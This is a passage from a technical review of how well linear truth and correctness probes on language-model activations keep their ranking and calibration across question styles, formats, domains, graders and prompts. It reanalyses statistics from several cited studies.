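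The experiment used four language models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each, Mishra and colleagues trained logistic regression probes with an L2 penalty (C = 1) on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 questions in all four styles. Every test question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so half the answers are correct in every style and the base rate can't explain any change in calibration.

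| Test style | Perplexity | AUROC, trained on textbook style | AUROC, trained on the test style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Colloquial | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

The AUROCs are averages over the four models. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here Gemma-2-2B. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token.

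The textbook-trained probe's score falls by 0.095 on average when it moves from textbook style to the other three styles. Chance is 0.5, so the probe loses about a third of its margin over chance on average, and more than half on clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues describe the truth direction as largely robust to style, which overstates its robustness.

The last column separates two causes of the loss. On patient questions, a probe trained in that style does as well as a textbook probe does on textbook questions, so the activations still contain the information and the textbook-trained weights are slightly wrong for it. On clinical notes, even a probe trained on notes reaches only 0.684. About two-thirds of the loss remains after retraining, so the activations seem to separate right from wrong answers less well on notes.

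These averages are also optimistic, because Mishra and colleagues used the test results to pick the best layer for each model and style. Someone with only textbook labels would choose the layer that works best on textbook questions, which raises the average loss to 0.160. Training on an equal mixture of the four styles recovers an average of 0.061 in the other three styles and loses at most 0.033 on textbook questions.

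A difference-of-means probe lost less than logistic regression when the style changed (0.075) and beat it on clinical notes by 0.070. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the L2 penalty makes the logistic probe fit textbook style too closely. A penalty that is too weak seems a more likely explanation. As the penalty grows, the direction of a logistic probe trained on balanced data approaches the difference between the class means, which is the direction the difference-of-means probe uses.

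### New specialties and new exam collections

Of the 500 questions, 351 are labeled with one of 15 medical specialties. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on seven specialties and tested them on the other eight, using textbook style throughout and five random splits. Average AUROC fell from 0.784 to 0.753. For individual models and splits, the change ranged from a loss of 0.120 to a gain of 0.058.

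The specialties differ more than this. Averaged over models and styles, AUROC was 0.710 for rheumatology and 0.859 for nephrology. A probe calibrated over all specialties together could therefore lose its calibration when the mix of questions changes.

To change the source, they applied the textbook-trained probe to 500 medical questions from MMLU and 500 from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. AUROC fell by an average of 0.12 on MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA, where it was 0.561, little better than chance. These tests keep the layer that was best on MedQA textbook questions, so the comparable loss for a change of style is 0.160 rather than 0.095, which is larger than the loss on MMLU.

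MedMCQA questions average about 14 words. To test whether their short format causes the loss, Mishra and colleagues had Claude expand 100 of them into patient stories averaging 58 words, keeping both answers word for word. The AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the original questions. They conclude by elimination that the cause is probably how MedMCQA's items are built, especially the wrong answers.

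Part of the 0.21 loss probably has a different cause. The move from MedQA to MedMCQA changes both the source of the questions and whether Claude wrote the answers, and the second change probably accounts for some of the loss. In another of their tests, Claude rewrote the answers to those 100 questions as well, and the same probe's AUROC rose to 0.727. Claude had also rewritten every answer in the probe's training data, and it tends to make right answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counts words has an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA test questions, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers.

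Mishra and colleagues reply that the probe does more than measure length. When they trained and tested it on MedQA's original answers, where word count scores 0.52, it still reached 0.653. That is a good reason to believe the probe detects something besides length, but it also means that the score of about 0.775 on rewritten answers overstates how well a probe does on the original ones. Mishra and colleagues add that none of their comparisons depends on length because they built all the inputs with the same procedure. This is true of the comparisons between styles and between specialties, but the main tests on MMLU and MedMCQA used original answers.

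A probe that relied on length would give confident scores whenever two answers differ in length, whether or not the longer one is right.

They also tested 84 medical questions that patients had posted on Reddit, using right and wrong claims of nearly equal length. The MedQA probe reached 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two Gemma models. On the larger models, the probe therefore still picks up some signal without the length cue. However, Claude produced some of the wrong claims by negating the right ones, and a probe that tends to score negated sentences as wrong would classify those correctly regardless of their medical content.

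### Calibration across the four styles

Mishra and colleagues report ECE, computed with ten equal-width bins, for the four styles but not for new specialties, MMLU, MedMCQA or the Reddit questions. To test post-hoc calibration, they split the 100 test questions into two halves, each with 50 questions and 100 answers. They fitted the calibration maps on one half and measured ECE on the other.

| Style | Raw ECE, all 200 answers | Raw ECE, 100 answers | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
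|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.221 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.283 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.336 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.318 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.290 | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Each row averages results over the four language models, so the bottom row covers 16 combinations of model and style. The last two columns use the same 100 answers as the column before them.

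Most of the raw error is present before the style changes. The mean ECE on all 200 answers is 0.221 for textbook questions and 0.312 for the other three styles. A lightly penalized probe is likely to be overconfident when it is trained on only 800 activations of 2,304 to 4,096 entries each.

Mishra and colleagues treat an ECE below 0.05 as well calibrated. After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations meets that standard (Gemma-2-2B on textbook questions, at 0.048). With 100 answers, even a perfectly calibrated probe would often fail it. The rule of thumb for sampling noise gives an expected ECE of 0.10 if the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Platt scaling narrows the range of scores, and in one reported example it changed 1.000 to 0.795 and 0.003 to 0.249. A perfectly calibrated probe would average an ECE of about 0.09 if its scores were spread evenly over that narrower range,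 and about 0.05 if they clustered at the two ends. Having exactly equal numbers of right and wrong answers lowers these figures somewhat. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* recommends bins with equal numbers of items, which give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

The raw scores are badly calibrated. The lowest of the 16 ECEs on all 200 answers is 0.194, and noise alone would give about 0.07. After Platt scaling, the ECE for textbook style is 0.086, which could be mostly noise. The other styles have ECEs of 0.135 to 0.166, which are probably too high to be mostly noise.

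The paper doesn't make clear whether Mishra and colleagues fitted new calibration maps for each style or applied the textbook maps to all of them. The results suggest the latter. Isotonic regression did almost as well as Platt scaling on textbook questions, so 100 labels were enough for it there. If it had been refitted on 100 labels from each style, it should have done about equally well on all of them, but its ECE was 0.318 on patient questions. Mishra and colleagues attribute the weak isotonic results to overfitting, but that should have hurt the textbook result too. If the maps did come from textbook questions, the Platt column shows how well a calibration map carries over to a new style. Platt scaling removes about 60% of the error in each of the other styles, but leaves 1.6 to 1.9 times as much error as it does on textbook questions.

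Llama-3-8B's best cutoff varies from 0.04 to 1.00, which shows one way the scores go wrong. The table lists the cutoffs alongside the shares of answers scored above 0.5, which can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 that Mishra and colleagues report.

| Style | Right answers above 0.5 | Wrong answers above 0.5 | Best cutoff | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
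| Textbook | 74% | 26% | 0.64 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Patient | 51% | 22% | 0.97 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 84% | 65% | 1.00 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 45% | 19% | 0.04 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

In every style, half of the answers are right, but the probe accepts about 75% of the clinical notes and 32% of the colloquial answers. The style seems to shift many logits up or down together. A separate Platt intercept for each style could correct this, but fitting it requires labelled answers in that style.

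The large differences between the best cutoffs make the problem look worse than it is. Raw scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a large change in the cutoff changes few of the probe's classifications. On patient questions, moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.97 leads the probe to classify only six more of the 200 answers correctly. The cutoffs were also chosen on the test answers, and the layer was chosen separately for each style, so the four cutoffs may belong to different probes.

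### Negated answers and P(True)

Mishra and colleagues read the most confident errors of the Llama-3-8B probe, eight for each style. In 14 of the 32 cases, the probe accepted a wrong answer that sounded medically plausible. In 11, it was confidently wrong about both answers to the same question. In the other seven, it rejected a correct answer that contained a negation. For example, it scored the correct statement that bromocriptine was not likely to be the cause of a patient's symptoms at 0.000. We don't know how many correct negated answers the probe accepted, so we can't calculate an error rate for negation from these cases.

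They also compared the probe with P(True), which they read from the same yes/no prompt. Averaged over the styles, the probe's AUROC was higher than P(True)'s by 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 on Gemma-3-4B, with almost no difference on the two larger models. P(True)'s AUROC fell less when the style changed (0.063, compared with 0.095 for the probe).

According to the paper, the probe's remaining advantage on the larger models is that it works before the model generates an answer. This advantage is small here because P(True) needs only the probabilities for the first token after the prompt, which take one pass through the model and no training labels. The comparison covers only ranking because the paper gives no ECE for P(True).

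### Typos, odd word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about wording. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, inserting negations, or translating them into French and Spanish. They used linear probes, small neural networks and P(True) to measure how well ten language models separated true from false statements.

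Before any change to the text, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true/false statements for Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC fell as the altered text became more unusual, as measured by perplexity. The small neural networks also lost AUROC on the other three datasets. On exam questions, their AUROC fell about as fast for the questions the model answers correctly as for the full set.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered dataset and tested it on statements with the same alteration. No probe had to transfer, so a lower AUROC suggests that the activations themselves separate true from false statements less well. Part of the drop could still come from the layer, which they chose using the unaltered statements.

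The paper summarizes each result as the slope of AUROC against perplexity, and these slopes are hard to compare. For Llama-3.1-8B, the neural network's slope is about −0.4 on the simple statements and −1.76 on MMLU. The paper calls the slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't be steeper than −1, so the scale is unclear.

The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, has the steepest slopes, and Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make representations less robust. However, a larger model may assign the altered text a higher probability. The same fall in AUROC would then occur over a smaller range of perplexity and give a steeper slope. A flat slope does not always indicate robustness either. For Gemma-3-4B, the linear probe's slope is 0.00 on all four datasets, probably because the probe never learned to rank the statements.

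Two of the alterations are exceptions to the link between perplexity and AUROC. Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered AUROC more than the perplexity would predict, so a probe can fail even on text with low perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the activation probes, but it lowered the AUROC of P(True).

Haller and colleagues infer from the negation result that earlier failures came from the trained probes rather than from the language models' representations. Bao and colleagues had argued nearly the reverse. Both results fit the two-direction model of Bürger and colleagues if truth is readable from affirmative and negated statements along different directions, and if those directions lie closer together in stronger models.

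Milder rewording can hurt a probe's performance a little or a lot. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) adds openings such as "Simply put" to right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. A probe on Qwen2-7B, trained on the original answers, had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, a drop of 7.2%. This is an easy test because the answer stays the same.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), the AUROC of an "honesty direction" for models trained to give false answers fell from at least 0.9997 on the original questions to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing a few words lowered the AUROC as much as translating the question into another language and back. This direction reflects the effects of that training rather than the truth of a statement, so the result may not carry over to truth probes.

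### What a loss of ranking means for the scores

The medical study and the perturbation study agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, ranking mostly gets worse as the text becomes more unusual. In the medical study, the four styles have the same order by perplexity as by loss of AUROC. Both studies also find professional medicine hard. Of the five medical MMLU subjects that Mishra and colleagues tested, it has the lowest AUROC for the transferred probe and the steepest slope in Haller and colleagues' results.

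The two groups disagree about how much performance a probe can lose and still count as robust, and they also test different things. Haller and colleagues test whether the activations still carry a readable truth signal after the text is altered, while Mishra and colleagues test whether one set of probe weights can read that signal in several styles. The clinical notes show both problems, because retraining on notes raises the AUROC, but not to the textbook level.

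A probe can lose AUROC in either way and still be calibrated. For example, a probe retrained on garbled statements could be perfectly calibrated with most of its scores close to 0.5. Calibration error arises when a probe is applied to harder text and its scores stay as extreme as before. Haller and colleagues report no calibration measure, so their experiments show only that calibrated scores would have to be less extreme on unusual text.

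A simple model gives an idea of its size. Suppose a probe is calibrated on its home data, half of the answers are right, and the logits of right and of wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread. Now a shift moves the two averages closer together but changes neither the spread nor the midpoint. The AUROC is Φ(gap / (√2 · spread)), where the gap is the distance between the two averages and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The correct log-odds are proportional to the gap, so

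correct logit = old logit · Φ⁻¹(new AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(old AUROC)

The next table applies this to the losses that Mishra and colleagues measured.

| Change | AUROC before | AUROC after | What a score of 0.80 should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| New specialties | 0.784 | 0.753 | 0.77 |
| Other styles, average | 0.780 | 0.685 | 0.70 |
| MMLU medical questions | 0.772 | 0.653 | 0.67 |
| Clinical notes | 0.780 | 0.631 | 0.65 |
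| MedMCQA | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.57 |

Under this model, a change of specialty has little effect, but a score of 0.80 on MedMCQA corresponds to only slightly more than a 50% chance of being correct. The two style rows understate the effect for a probe that has to keep its textbook layer. The model also omits shifts that move all the logits in one direction, like the one that led the Llama-3-8B probe to accept 75% of the clinical notes. Anyone with the saved MedMCQA scores and labels could check the last row directly.

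## True/false, multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Expanding short medical exam questions into patient stories hardly changed a probe's AUROC, but the answers stayed the same. Changing the question format usually changes the answers too. It affects how many of the scored answers are right, where the wrong ones come from, which token the probe reads and how answers are graded.

### What a score refers to in each format

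| Format | What the probe scores | Base rate | Source of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false statements | A written statement | Usually 50%, chosen by the builder | Someone wrote them |
| Four options, scored separately | The question with one option | 25% | Written distractors |
| Four options, model picks one | The model's choice | The model's accuracy | Distractors that the model chose |
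| Open-ended | The model's own text | The model's accuracy, according to a grader | The model's own errors |

"Multiple choice" covers two probing tasks. A probe can score every option, in which case one item in four is correct on four-option questions, regardless of the model's accuracy. It can also score only the option the model picks, and then the base rate equals the model's accuracy, which can be far higher. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five open language models pick lettered options on MMLU and on SciQ, a set of science questions, and accuracy ranged from 0.646 to 0.964.

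The second kind of multiple choice differs from open-ended answering in that the model can guess correctly by luck. Suppose a model knows an answer with probability p and otherwise guesses at random among four options. It is right with probability p without the options and p + (1 − p)/4 with them. An open-ended score of 0.02 should therefore become 0.27, 0.20 should become 0.40, and 0.90 should become 0.93. Platt scaling can't reproduce this map because its output has no floor at 0.25. A Platt map that converts 0.02 and 0.90 correctly would turn 0.20 into 0.61 instead of 0.40.

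The token position at which a probe reads activations also depends on the question format. For a statement or a supplied answer, the probe can read the last token, after the model has processed the whole claim. *Inside-Out* (2025) trains a logistic probe on activations from a question followed by an answer. It found similar performance whether the text presented the answer as the model's own or asked the model to verify it. Similar performance doesn't show that a probe calibrated with one prompt stays calibrated with the other.

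Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, instead read activations at the last token before the final answer, after the model has written out its reasoning. This gives one score per attempt, so it can't score four options separately.

Wrong answers also differ in how hard they are to detect. Kim and Kang gave models answers and asked for the probability that each was correct. The models rated the reference answer only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave wrong answers from other models an average probability of 0.761, compared with 0.183 for answers taken from unrelated questions, though the latter figure comes from a different set of questions. These are verbalized confidences, but a probe calibrated on obviously false statements could also assign high probabilities to plausible errors.

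### Four options, read separately and together

Suppose a truth probe, calibrated on balanced statements, gives the four options of a multiple-choice question raw scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Read as probabilities, these scores mean that two options are likely to be true, although only one can be right. The scores add up to 2.2 instead of 1, and their mean is 0.55, but the base rate is 0.25. If every question produced these scores, the ECE over all options would be at least 0.30, the difference between the mean score and the base rate.

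| Treatment | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Corrected to a base rate of 25% | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Score divided by the sum of scores | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Odds divided by the sum of odds | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The base-rate correction divides the odds of each option by 3. The corrected scores still add up to about 1.5, because each is based only on the evidence about its own option. If label shift holds, 75% of options with a raw score of 0.9 are correct, but that average includes questions in which the other three options score much lower than B does here.

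Dividing each score by the sum is the simplest way to use all four. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, do this when a model's stated probabilities for the options don't add up to 1. For separate probe scores, Bayes' rule leads to a different formula. If option A is right, its activation comes from the distribution for true items and the other three come from the distribution for false items. We can divide the likelihood of this case by the likelihood of all four activations under the distribution for false items. Only the ratio p(h | true) / p(h | false) for option A remains, and the odds of a calibrated score are proportional to that ratio. The same holds for B, C and D, so

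P(option i is right) = odds of i / sum of the odds, where odds = score / (1 − score)

The odds here are 9, 4, 0.43 and 0.25, which give option A a probability of 0.66. The formula assumes that each option is equally likely to be right beforehand and that the four options' activations are independent once we know which one is right. Under these assumptions, dividing A's score by the sum of all four scores gives a probability that is much too low, 0.41. The independence assumption can't hold exactly, because all four options share a question.

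Normalizing the odds removes any error that adds the same amount to all four logits, including a wrong base rate, but it doesn't correct overconfidence. If the probe's logits are twice as large as they should be, option A should get a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.66.

Normalizing scores across options is justified when exactly one option is right. TruthfulQA's single-answer multiple-choice version meets this condition, but its other version, MC2, doesn't. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes MC2 as allowing several true options and measuring their normalized total probability. That is a reasonable measure for the whole set, but normalizing truth scores would make them wrong as probabilities for individual answers. If three answers are true, a perfect probe gives each a score of 1, and normalization would cut each to 0.33.

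The list also has to contain the right answer. If a model writes four candidate answers and all are wrong, normalization still forces their scores to add up to 1. Two options that mean the same thing cause a similar problem, because normalization splits the probability between them when both are right.

The measured ECE also depends on which answers are scored. Michael and colleagues compute it only on the option a model favours. With normalized scores, the favoured option always gets at least 0.5 when there are two options and at least 0.25 when there are four. Their test of supplied answers has no such minimum, because the model rates a single answer, which is wrong about half the time.

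### Training on one format and testing on another

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test of transfer between formats in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They compared three correctness estimators for LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. The first was a small neural network trained on the model's final-layer activations. The second added trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the activations. The third combined the adapters with a prompt asking whether the answer was correct.

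The main experiment used about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets for training and tested on MMLU in two formats. The open-ended format removed the answer options, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the model's answer matched the correct option. The probe on frozen activations beat the untrained baselines on multiple choice, but good results on open-ended answers required both the adapters and the prompt. With both, 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful for training as 20,000.

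Kapoor and colleagues then trained the estimators on one MMLU format and tested them on the other. Transfer from multiple choice to open-ended answers was harder than the reverse. In the harder direction, the probe did not generalize well, but the estimator with adapters and a prompt did better than a probe trained on open-ended answers. The paper plots the ECEs without listing them, so it is unclear how much the probe's calibration worsened. Lucky guesses could explain part of the difference between directions, because an estimator trained on multiple-choice questions learns that even unfamiliar ones have a 25% chance of being answered correctly.

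Their test on coding problems shows that the base rate can strongly affect calibration, even for the best of the three estimators. LLaMA-2 7B solved only 3.2% of the problems. The estimator ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but its ECE was 0.464. With so few correct solutions, that ECE implies a mean score between 0.43 and 0.50. An untrained yes/no query had a much worse AUROC (0.57) but a slightly better ECE (0.410). On Mistral 7B, which solved 27.4%, the trained estimator cut the ECE from 0.702 to 0.214.

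Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the estimator judged the answers or just recognized difficult questions. They replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original correctness labels, so the estimator could learn only which questions the model tends to get right. This estimator did much worse than the same one trained on the real answers, and about as well as the frozen-activation probe. General-purpose sentence embeddings also did about as well as the probe. The probe may therefore have relied mostly on the question.

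Few later studies measure calibration across formats. Bao and colleagues also applied their Llama-3.1-8B probes for true/false statements to MMLU exam questions and to TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. For MMLU, they took 50 questions from each of 57 subjects and paired each question with its right answer and one wrong option. For TriviaQA, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model.

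The truth probes generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on 70% of the same MMLU pairs. Clean training data can therefore be at least as useful as training data that matches the test format. The model probably knows most of the simple facts in the truth probes' training statements and fewer of the exam answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved classification, but it improved calibration only for the support vector machine on TriviaQA. The support vector machine was the best calibrated probe overall, probably helped by its Platt scaling.

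On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the sampled answers were right. The support vector machine scored 80.3% of them above 0.5, and 64.1% of those were right. These shares imply that it accepted 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The base rate is too close to 50% to explain so many false acceptances. A more likely cause is that the probe scores the model's own errors higher than false statements written by people. The shares don't prove that the probe is miscalibrated, since the accepted answers may have had a mean score near 0.64.

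Xi and colleagues report much better calibration, but they trained and tested their probe only on open-ended questions. They trained a logistic probe with an L2 penalty on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on four datasets, with 1,000 questions per dataset and ten attempts at each question.

| Test set, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Probe ECE |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.014 |
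| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.075 |

On EntityQuestions, the probe's scores must have fallen with the model's accuracy, as they would if the probe detected difficulty. Correcting for the label shift from 72.9% to 26.7% would lower every logit by 2.0, but the uncorrected scores already had an ECE no larger than sampling noise could produce. On SimpleQA-Verified, the ECE is larger than the base rate, so the result is weaker than it looks. With another model, Ministral-3-8B, the ECE was 0.023 on TriviaQA, 0.043 on EntityQuestions and 0.106 on NQ-open.

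Xi and colleagues also measured AUROC among attempts at the same question, using only questions with both right and wrong attempts. It was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, well below the AUROC over all attempts. Most of the probe's ranking ability comes from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't.

A correctness probe's ability to detect question difficulty helps calibration on open-ended questions, but not when the probe scores four options separately, because one option in four is then right however hard the question is. A probe that gave 0.9 to all four options of an easy question would be too high by 0.65 on average. By contrast, when a truth probe is trained on one right and one wrong answer per question, difficulty doesn't help it predict the labels, so its scores may not fall when the questions get harder.

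### Graders and prompts

Grading a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing letters, but for an open-ended answer someone has to decide whether, for example, "NYC" matches "New York City". The base rate of correct answers depends on such decisions. Kim and Kang graded the same answers under two rules, both of which ignored case and punctuation. The default rule accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or was contained in one, while the stricter rule required an exact match. Averaged over five models and three datasets, accuracy was 0.493 under the default rule and 0.387 under exact matching. They left out TruthfulQA because almost no answer to it matched exactly.

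The effect of exact matching on the study's comparison of verbalized confidence with token probability depended on the prompt used to read the token probability. When Kim and Kang read it after the bare question, it was usually below accuracy, while verbalized confidence was above accuracy. Stricter grading therefore brought accuracy closer to the token probability and further from the verbalized confidence, and the difference between the two measures' ECEs moved by 0.181 in favour of token probability. When they read the token probability in the prompt that had produced the answer, both measures were above accuracy, and stricter grading changed the difference by only 0.005. The difference in AUROC moved by about 0.03 in both cases.

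The grading rule affects a probe's ECE in the same way, because the effect depends only on scores and labels. Suppose a probe is calibrated under the lenient rule, and the strict rule lowers accuracy by 0.106 as above. The probe's mean score is then 0.106 too high, so its ECE is at least 0.106, even though the activations and answers haven't changed. The strict rule rejects about 21% of the answers that the lenient rule accepts. If it rejected them at random, a score of 0.80 should fall to 0.63, and no calibrated score could exceed 0.79. Platt scaling does not impose this ceiling. In practice, the rejected answers are probably longer or phrased differently, and a probe trained on exact-match labels could learn to predict the phrasing.

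Language models used as graders also make errors of this size. Kapoor and colleagues graded LLaMA-2 13B Chat's open-ended answers in five MMLU subjects by hand and compared its accuracy with estimates from three automatic methods. The estimates were off by an average of 16.8 percentage points when the method checked whether the reference answer appeared in the text, 8.7 when GPT-3.5 graded the answers and 4.5 when GPT-4 did. GPT-4's estimate for philosophy was off by 14.5 points. A probe perfectly calibrated to the human grades in every subject would have an average ECE of at least 0.087 against GPT-3.5's grades.

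Using the same grader for training and testing can hide such errors, because a probe may learn to predict the grader's mistakes. Xi and colleagues used one language model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, for all their labels. They checked 700 of its grades by hand and judged it reliable, which makes a large hidden error less likely.

Results depend on the prompt as well as the grader. In Kim and Kang's experiments, the average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 with the prompt that had produced them. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt also changed how the answers ranked. Switching between these two prompts reversed which measure had the better ECE in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The multiple-choice format was less sensitive to the prompt for four of the five models, probably because both multiple-choice prompts asked for a single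 letter.

Kim and Kang found that Platt scaling fitted with one prompt was less accurate with another. When they fitted it in the prompt that had produced the answers and applied it after the bare question, the Brier score was 0.128 higher than with scaling fitted after the bare question. The resulting score of about 0.33 is worse than scoring every answer 0.5. In the other direction, the increase was 0.049. Kim and Kang did not test probes, so the size of the effect on a probe is unknown. But the activation of an answer token also depends on the text before it, so a probe's calibration needs to be checked with the prompt that will be used in practice.

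## Transfer to new domains and new models

A probe calibrated on school arithmetic may later be applied to competition problems, trivia, or a newer language model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were less well calibrated there. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) found that probes for detecting wrong answers transfer mainly between tasks that require similar skills.

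### Four reasoning datasets

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, measured the AUROC and ECE of correctness probes applied to new datasets. They studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought and often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", merged the pieces so that each chunk contained an intermediate answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the answers. The probes read the last layer at the final token of each chunk.

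The next table gives AUROC followed by ECE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH contains harder problems, and AIME contains problems from a difficult American math competition. KnowLogic contains multiple-choice logic questions.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
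| Same dataset | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | – | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | – |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. This is a fairly easy test of calibration, because the model's intermediate answers are correct at similar rates on both (71% and 77% in the training sets).

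On AIME, all three transferred probes are badly calibrated. The probe trained on logic questions ranks AIME answers as well as a probe trained on AIME does, with an AUROC of 0.81, but it has the highest ECE in the table, 0.31. The GSM8K probe has the opposite problem on logic questions, where its ECE is only 0.10 but its AUROC is 0.56, so it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

Bad calibration matters here because Zhang and colleagues use the scores to decide when the model should stop reasoning. On MATH, stopping at the first answer that scored above 0.85 cut the generated text by about 24%, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The same threshold would be riskier on AIME, where the MATH probe's scores are too high on average.

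### How much the base rate explains

The paper lists the share of right answers for each training set, which is 35% for AIME. But the training problems come from the 1983 to 2024 contests, and the test problems come from 2025. We can work out the share in the test set from the results of the AIME-trained probe. The probe accepted 38% of the right answers, 37% of the answers it accepted were right, and 85% of its verdicts were correct. If π is the share of right answers, the probe wrongly rejected 0.62π of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.65π. Together these errors make up the 15% of verdicts that were incorrect, so π is about 12%.

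Rejecting every answer would therefore have been correct 88% of the time, more often than the AIME-trained probe was. The probe's ECE of 0.10 also reflects a change in base rate, even though the training and test problems come from the same competition.

Zhang and colleagues weight right answers in the loss by α times the ratio of wrong to right answers in the training set. This cancels the training set's base rate, and a probe learns as if the odds of a right answer were α to 1, so α determines the old base rate. For the logic probe, α is 0.7, which corresponds to a base rate of 41% (the actual share of right answers was 44%). For the MATH probe it is 2, or 67%, and for the GSM8K probe it is 3, or 75%.

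The table below estimates the ECE that label shift alone would produce. The estimates assume that each probe is calibrated at its old base rate, keeps its in-distribution AUROC, and has normally distributed logits with the same spread for right and wrong answers. The ranges cover two values of the old base rate, the actual share of right answers in the training data and the share implied by α.

| Move | ECE predicted by label shift | Measured ECE |
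|---|---|---|
| GSM8K to AIME | 0.43–0.46 | 0.25 |
| MATH to AIME | 0.37–0.46 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic to AIME | 0.27–0.30 | 0.31 |
| KnowLogic to GSM8K | 0.24–0.27 | 0.17 |
| KnowLogic to MATH | 0.23–0.26 | 0.19 |

The change in base rate is large enough to explain nearly all of the logic probe's error on AIME. Only 12% of the AIME answers are right, but if the probe's scores are too high throughout, their mean is about 0.43, almost the same as on logic questions. Correcting for the base rate would lower every logit by 1.6 to 1.8 and turn a score of 0.50 into about 0.15.

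However, this isn't pure label shift, which should have left the AUROC near 0.67. It rose to 0.81, though some of the rise could be chance. Only about 38 of the 323 test answers are right, so the AUROC's standard error is at least 0.04. The answers come from only 30 problems, and the standard error is larger if answers to the same problem resemble each other.

The two probes trained on maths were better calibrated than label shift predicts. An ECE of 0.25 means that the GSM8K probe's mean score on AIME is at most 0.37, compared with about 0.7 on GSM8K, so its scores fell substantially without any correction. This is probably because the activations also reflect how hard a problem is. Applying the full base-rate correction would reduce a score of 0.37 to about 0.03, which is far too low.

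Zhang and colleagues repeated the transfer tests on five other models. Their tables show identical in-domain results for every model, which must be a mistake, so the other figures in them should be treated with caution. If the transfer results are right, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B helps to check the role of the base rate. On the logic training questions, 21% of its answers were right. The logic-trained probe had an ECE of 0.05 on AIME, where about 15% of the model's answers were right, and 0.36 on GSM8K, where about 63% were.

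### Predicting success from the question alone

Some probes use only activations from the question, so they can't rely on signs of error in the answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* tests such probes on seven datasets. Each probe takes the activation at the question's last token, averaged over all layers, and predicts the fraction of 100 sampled answers that are correct. Error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual fractions. This is lower than an ordinary Brier score because it excludes the randomness of individual answers.

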